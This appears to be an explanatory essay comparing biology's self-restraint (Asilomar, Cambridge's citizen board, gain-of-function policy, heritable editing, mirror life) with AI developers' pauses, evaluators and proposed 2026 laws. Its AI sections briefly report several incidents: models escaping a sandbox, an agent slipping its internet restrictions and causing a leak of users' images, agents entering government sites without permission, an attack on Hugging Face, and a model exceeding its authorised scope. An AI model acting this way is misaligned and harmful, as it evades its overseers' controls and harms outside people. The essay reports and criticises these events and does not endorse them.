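In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought there was no danger and heckled the others, saying they could not even measure the risks. Most participants preferred to write the rules themselves because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones, according to Matthew Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025).

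They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle, that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The table gives examples for each level.

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
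|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, weakened bacteria |
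| High | Making a virulent pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, bacteria that cannot grow outside the laboratory |
| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None adequate, so scientists should wait |

The weakened bacteria were the meeting's main technical contribution. A bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory is less dangerous even if somebody spills it, whereas walls and filters depend on people following procedures. NIH adopted both kinds of barrier in its 1976 guidelines, with four physical levels (P1 to P4) and three biological ones (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so a spill would still leave about 10,000 alive, and ten litres would leave 100,000. This helps explain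 why the conference wanted extra precautions for large cultures and asked scientists to defer some experiments using more than ten litres.

NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, since it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the cells of two patients, in Israel and Italy, without his university's permission, and NIH took away some of his funding. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, so compliance was voluntary for companies that used no federal money.

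The 1975 statement described its risk levels as provisional, and NIH wrote a procedure for amending its guidelines. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed many of the rules. Watson's guess had been right, but nobody had the data to show it in 1974, and scientists learned it partly by doing the experiments under containment. The pause had delayed the experiments by about seven months.

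### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier recombinant DNA work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at containment levels P3 and P4. It also set up an advisory board.

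The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that a panel of supporters and opponents would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of experts, because scientists were divided, few lacked a preconceived view, and some had an interest in continuing the research. He therefore appointed eight residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor, and a physician who was the only specialist in infectious diseases.

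The board met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard both sides. Its members agreed in December that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some local additions. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists in favour had the more polished argument, but also that the existing data supported them.

The council accepted the advice in February 1977. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the law. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977):

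- Experiments at P3 had to use bacteria of at least level EK2, and nobody could do more hazardous ones in the city.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a community member from outside the institution.
- A city committee could inspect laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.
- If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, the city's committee had to approve the change.

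The board is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk when they have time, access to experts on both sides and a specific question. Its members also had a better claim to decide than the participants at Asilomar, since they lived near the laboratories. But a town can decide only for itself. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Barbara Ackerman, a councillor who supported the research, warned that if scientists could not do it in their laboratories, they would do it in "basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

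Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. When companies wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA, the Cambridge council recalled the board in 1980 (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city later set stricter rules for companies than for universities. Companies still came, and about 130 now hold permits for biological research there.

### What Asilomar left out

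The rules that came out of Asilomar worked well for the risk they addressed, but critics object to how the organisers chose that risk. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff argued that scientists narrowed the debate to the dangers they knew best, which shaped the kinds of regulation society could consider. One of the few non-scientists at the meeting largely agreed. When he brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar 25 years later, their consensus was that it had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety, according to a piece republished by the Genetic Literacy Project.

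The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the Asilomar meeting had not explicitly considered social and ethical implications, such as the eventual genetic engineering of humans (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The organisers also left out biological weapons, because an international convention signed in 1972 seemed to have dealt with them. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it.

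The meeting also left out money. A few weeks beforehand, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method. Cobb thinks that if the other participants had known, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

Narrowing the question is a trade-off, because a meeting that had tried to settle weapons, patents and human genetic engineering might have agreed on nothing. The anniversary meeting in February 2025 is some evidence for this. Its organisers invited 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous groups and many young researchers, and the meeting covered weapons, AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

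The participants issued 27 "entreaties", each of which needed only 10% of them to support it. One condemned biological weapons, and another proposed safeguards for AI in biology. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct that NIH could turn into rules, whereas the 2025 participants only asked other people to act. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported that groups outside the meeting disputed its legitimacy despite the wider invitations. The participants hardly discussed making viruses more dangerous or editing human embryos, two of the most contested topics in biology.

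### Viruses made more dangerous in the laboratory

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that somebody might copy the method.

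An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind in March 2012 after the researchers revised their papers. Thirty-nine flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause that January, which they extended to a year. No signatory is known to have broken it. But the pause came after the experiments that caused the alarm, and the researchers said it was meant to give them time to explain the benefits and governments time to review their rules.

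The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier answered that, with his laboratory's precautions, an infected worker would pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years. Their lower figure is more than three million times his. Someone who thinks Fouchier is almost certainly right, but allows a 1% chance that their lower figure is correct, should put the risk at about one in a million per year, about 33,000 times his estimate.

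The American government then stepped in four times:

- In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Virologists call such work *gain-of-function* research.
- In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a review of projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The panel met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects. The flu work of both Kawaoka and Fouchier was among those it approved.
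- In May 2024 it published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Like its predecessors, this covered only research with federal money.
- On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to start, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime.

Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The replacement came more than ten months late. By then, the dispute over whether a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic had made the subject political.

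*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This means work that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines, or recreating an extinct one.

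Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal might meet the definition. If it might, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Each year, that body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern, so a false statement has at least a 75% chance of escaping the audit that year. A researcher whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

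The ban does not cover privately funded research. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that the policy itself acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation. The policy also exempts work done purely on computers, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless the research involves countries or organisations on an official list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that an interagency group will monitor AI in biology.

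The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write detailed guidance, though NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says 120 days. Projects that NIH has already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks. That would be a real loss if the banned work would have produced better vaccines, which critics of that work doubt.

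NIH also proposed in August to replace the guidelines that date from 1976. Its draft would cover all biohazards, not just recombinant DNA, and cut paperwork for low-risk work, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

### Gene-edited children

Editing an embryo's genes changes nearly every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child can pass the changes on. This could not kill everyone, and the harm would fall first on the children and their descendants. But the case shows how a norm can fail when one person can break it.

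*Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut 2015) describes how a group of prominent biologists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing in April 2015. An international summit that December concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until the safety issues were resolved and there was broad social agreement. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The edits were meant to make the girls resistant to HIV, although doctors could already reliably prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

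He Jiankui did not think he was breaking the rules. To support his plans, he cited a 2017 report by the American national academies that said trials might be permissible under strict conditions. When a condition is vague, each researcher judges whether he has met it, so the decision falls to the most optimistic one. Several scientists abroad also knew of his intentions, and some urged him to stop, but nobody raised a public alarm in time.

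In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable human genome editing and suggested that it last five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, evaluated the case openly and found broad agreement among its people. The scientific academies preferred an international commission. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) called the commission "premature and problematic" because it would let the academies set the agenda for everyone.

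Heritable editing is now illegal in most countries, but commercial interest in it has grown. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said they would work towards using it to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and said it would not proceed unless research showed that editing was safe. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. They include companies that edit the genes of existing patients, which have a commercial reason to favour caution because a badly edited baby could turn the public against the whole field.

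### Mirror life

Many biological molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, and most estimates put the capability at least ten years away.

Some scientists had been working towards a mirror cell, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs that the body's enzymes cannot break down. One of them was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. She had already stopped this work when she and 37 others warned in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

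The property that makes mirror drugs attractive would make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune cells recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and they cut up bacterial proteins to show the pieces to the cells that organise antibody production. Mirror molecules have the wrong shape, and enzymes cannot cut them well. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in people, animals or plants with little resistance. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators could not digest it. It could still live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. If it spread through soil and oceans, nobody would know how to remove it.

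No one has tested this on a real mirror organism, and the argument relies on experiments with individual mirror molecules. Mirror bacteria might grow slowly, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. But the harm would be irreversible and worldwide, and researchers would give up little by holding back while the capability is a long way off and the useful molecules can be made without a living cell.

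The response to mirror organisms has been unusually quick. Scientists discussed the danger at Asilomar in February 2025 and at a dedicated conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. The International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium the same year. The American policy of July 2026 classes making mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs, but building one is also among the hardest steps towards a mirror cell.

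### Four cases compared

| Case | Did people foresee the hazard before the capability existed? | Did outsiders take part? | Did anyone defect? | Could evidence lift the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Only just, as the first experiments succeeded | Few at Asilomar, but citizens decided in Cambridge | Nobody during the pause, a few people later | Yes, and it did |
| Gain-of-function research | Not in time, since the pause followed the experiments | Officials and advisers, with little public involvement | No known signatory of the 2012 pause | The early pauses ended when officials had new procedures, not new evidence of safety |
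| Heritable editing | Yes, decades earlier | Some ethicists and patients, mostly on terms that scientists set | Yes, He Jiankui | Yes in principle, but the conditions were vague |
| Mirror life | Yes, by a decade or more | Ethicists and officials soon after the warning | Nobody known, since nobody can yet do it | Yes, if strong evidence of safety appears |

Foresight alone did not protect the norm against heritable editing. By 2018 any competent fertility laboratory could have broken it with a common gene-editing tool, and the unilateralist's curse is strongest when so many can act. The norm against mirror life has a better chance because very few groups could attempt it now, and they include people who signed the warning.

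Including outsiders seems to do more for a rule's legitimacy than for compliance with it. Nearly everyone obeyed the 1974 pause, which scientists alone had called, while the ethicists at the 2015 summit did not stop He Jiankui. But the Cambridge rules lasted, and companies accepted them, partly because residents had examined the question themselves.

### What carries over to AI

The five frontier AI developers, or six or seven with the leading Chinese ones, could agree on a pause more easily than hundreds of biology laboratories. However, this advantage applies only to training the most capable models, not to altering models that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added the missing data and posted the altered model online, according to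 Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is the commercial stakes. The scientists who paused in 1974 gave up a few months' lead over their rivals. The Cohen–Boyer patent earned about $255 million over its lifetime, but Anthropic raised more than 300 times that when it listed its shares. Nobody had a product that depended on mirror bacteria. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and thinks it is already too late to do much about present AI. Commercial interest doesn't always make it too late to act, because Cambridge regulated genetic manufacturing while investors were rushing into it. But Cobb's argument is a good reason to settle the rules for recursive self-improvement before any company depends on it.

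Biology's most effective sanction, withholding grants, would also be unavailable against frontier AI developers, because they rely on private investment. NIH could end a career this way, but even the strict American policy of 2026 reaches only people and institutions that take federal money. A government that wanted similar control over AI developers would need a licensing law, or would have to use its power as a customer.

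The principle of matching containment to risk carries over to AI, but AI is harder to contain. Berg and his colleagues could weaken a bacterium and then measure how many survived outside the laboratory. A bacterium does not look for a way out, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test. AI developers also want to sell access to their models, while the designers of a P4 laboratory wanted only data to leave it.

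Evidence that would justify lifting restraint may also take longer to gather for AI than it did for genetic engineering. Geneticists found that bacteria had always exchanged DNA in nature, which made their own experiments seem less strange. Tests of one AI model provide much less evidence about a more capable successor. A moratorium on AI would therefore need conditions that somebody can check. Without them, it would end as the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research did, once officials had agreed on a procedure, or it might never end.

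The Cambridge ordinance comes closest to a workable example of how to regulate a company. It banned certain experiments, gave a local committee the right to inspect, put an outsider on each institution's own committee and allowed closure for violations. Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and the city's director of environmental health told Cambridge Day that the clear rules were part of the attraction. A state that hosts AI data centres could write something similar. But an accident in a Cambridge laboratory would have threatened Cambridge first, so the people who made the rules had the strongest reason to get them right. The residents of a town with a data centre have less reason to, because they are in no more danger from a rogue AI model than anyone else and may want the jobs.

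## How AI developers and governments apply caution norms now

Under the Cambridge ordinance, anyone could find out who decided on an experiment, who could refuse it, who inspected the laboratory and what happened to an institution that broke the rules. These things are harder to find out for AI. In most cases where AI developers had shown restraint by December 2026, the company building the model itself decided whether to hold it back, checked its own compliance and could change its mind.

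### Pauses and delays

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document about the safeguards its models need, used to commit the company to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is, and because its American rivals are so close, it may seldom find that lead large enough to allow a pause.

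OpenAI has paused more often, but only after something went wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had stopped frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and launched GPT-6 Astra a few days later. In September it again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, by then one of its agents had found a gap in its internet restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images, and agents had also got into government websites without permission. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved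 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, but at the start of December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. Rivals can hardly match a company's restraint if they don't know whether it is still holding back.

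No incident forced Anthropic's six-week delay. The company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. More than 100 additional employees are due to move to safety work, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

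Outsiders cannot confirm when the training would otherwise have begun. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in its share filing in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month. This supports the company's account somewhat, since a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. Securities law protects investors from being misled, but it cannot establish whether six weeks is enough. The delay is also shorter than the four months for which Anthropic says it held back its Mythos model earlier in 2026.

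Companies kept releasing products in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI did restricted Google. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

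### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, though the model can work on safety and alignment during that time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

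Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old model they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one. A 14-day wait therefore delays them by 2.3 days, and a 90-day wait by 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The measure therefore has the most effect when each model is much better at research than the last, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

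Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reached a larger figure and still found it pitiful. He supposed that it would take six more generations of Claude before Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI, and generously assumed that no progress would happen during the 14-day wait for each one. The waits would give humanity 84 more days in total, or only 14 with the 20% figure above.

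The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and the difference between 14 and 90 days matters more for this purpose. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If models kept arriving every six weeks or so, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of capability research until after its successor had finished training, while a 14-day wait would end well before then. However, Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might not apply to many of these models.

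Nobody outside Anthropic is known to be checking the 14 days. The company also decides which work counts as safety research, although methods for understanding or steering a model can make it more capable too. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks even the longer waits are "too fast" and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

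Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei believes that waiting 60 to 90 days would be safer but will not do so unless his competitors must do the same. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. His view is one side of a debate over whether a leading developer should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against stopping in November 2026, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, published replies criticizing his argument.

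If rivals carried on, an AI company that stopped development would achieve little and might leave the field to less careful companies, which is the race argument for continuing. But if a company worth about a trillion dollars stopped because it feared its own product, its decision would be far stronger evidence for legislators than an essay. No leading developer has tried this, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

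### Appeals to slow down together

Employees in the industry called for collective restraint in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, before their chief executives did. In September Amodei used the letter's title phrase for his own goal. Employees cannot order a slowdown, but they have some leverage because, as Amodei describes, companies compete for recruits.

Amodei had argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could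 greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is legally difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so Amodei asked for government support.

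OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) backed the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with it. Sam Altman told his staff he might seek a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a regulatory gate for frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But by the end of November no company had announced a joint limit on training, and Google had released its four models.

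OpenAI's statement of 30 November goes further in principle than Amodei's essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should promise the same. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed people, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But they did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits, what governments would do, or how society would make its decision.

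The thresholds also need a measure that outsiders can trust. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. A model that gives the actual next words a geometric average probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and better models score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the improvement a model gains by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published scores with its own internal code, so nobody else can verify them. A company's model could become much more dangerous without crossing such a threshold.

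### Outside reviewers inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to admitting them, OpenAI then did the same, and Anthropic has since begun working with some.

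Mowshowitz praised the commitment but wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that it had not fully held up in practice. Companies do give evaluators access, but not to everything an employee could see, because they have intellectual property to protect.

The best evidence of what such access can achieve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how capable and dangerous AI systems are. It spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic arranged this study before it committed to embedded evaluators, and describes the two as separate. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

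METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

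The benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real progress. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, because one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. It also found that people still led the research and AI mainly assisted them. METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress over the next year, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

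METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also records that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and freely publish its main conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Szilard had a reason similar to the second of these for keeping fission secret in 1939, but Anthropic, unlike Szilard, profits from the secrecy.

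The study still revealed that Anthropic was less certain about how much AI was speeding up its research than its public wording suggested. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty in such an estimate is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

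Anthropic's policy ties its precautions to how much AI accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading these findings, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had also passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR can publish its opinion but cannot stop a training run, so Anthropic decides whether to accept these assessments.

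### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord includes steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed, and covers companies that had made no such promise, including Meta.

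Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it and warned that the public would be at risk if even one company backed away from its voluntary commitments. If each of the five frontier developers had an independent 90% chance of keeping its commitments, the chance that all five would do so would be about 59%.

An auditor may also be lenient, especially if the company can choose among several, and companies with the most to hide are likely to choose the most lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic published a proposed legal framework in June that would address this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

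### Amodei's proposed law

In his November essay Amodei proposed five elements for American legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block those that failed.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
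- A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve later models for 60 to 90 days.
- The government could block training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Companies would remain liable for harm even if they obeyed these rules, and states could pass stricter ones. The June framework had added requirements such as a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious incidents within 15 days. The result would be much closer to reactor licensing than anything American AI developers face now, because an outsider could block a model before it went into use.

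Some critics doubt that the rules would work. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the essay but thought that a company could easily satisfy a reporting rule without becoming safer. He noted that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy as well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies would continue to act dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection is weaker against a safety-case rule, because not knowing how dangerous a model will be would then count against going ahead.

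Others doubt that Anthropic means it. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yet in June the company had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

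Two days after the full text emerged, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the part about state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, was not reassured. He called the essay very good but noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay recommends. As a test, he proposed that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, but his essay names no bill or sponsor.

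### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar replied to Amodei's essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

Unlike Amodei's proposal, the bill addresses whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. It would move that decision from companies to elected legislators. A regulator would still need a workable definition of superintelligence, because current models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others. The ban would also bind only companies within reach of American law, so it would not resolve Amodei's worry about authoritarian rivals.

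### State and European law

Several American states have acted while Congress has not. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It does not let the state block a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company of Anthropic's size. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Such laws are useful mainly because they make information public, and a company that publishes a false account of its safety work can face penalties.

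Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the maker of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for refusing. A company could avoid this by leaving the European market, but its model could still affect Europeans. The Act contains little about models that developers use only inside their own laboratories, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028.

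### Washington and Beijing

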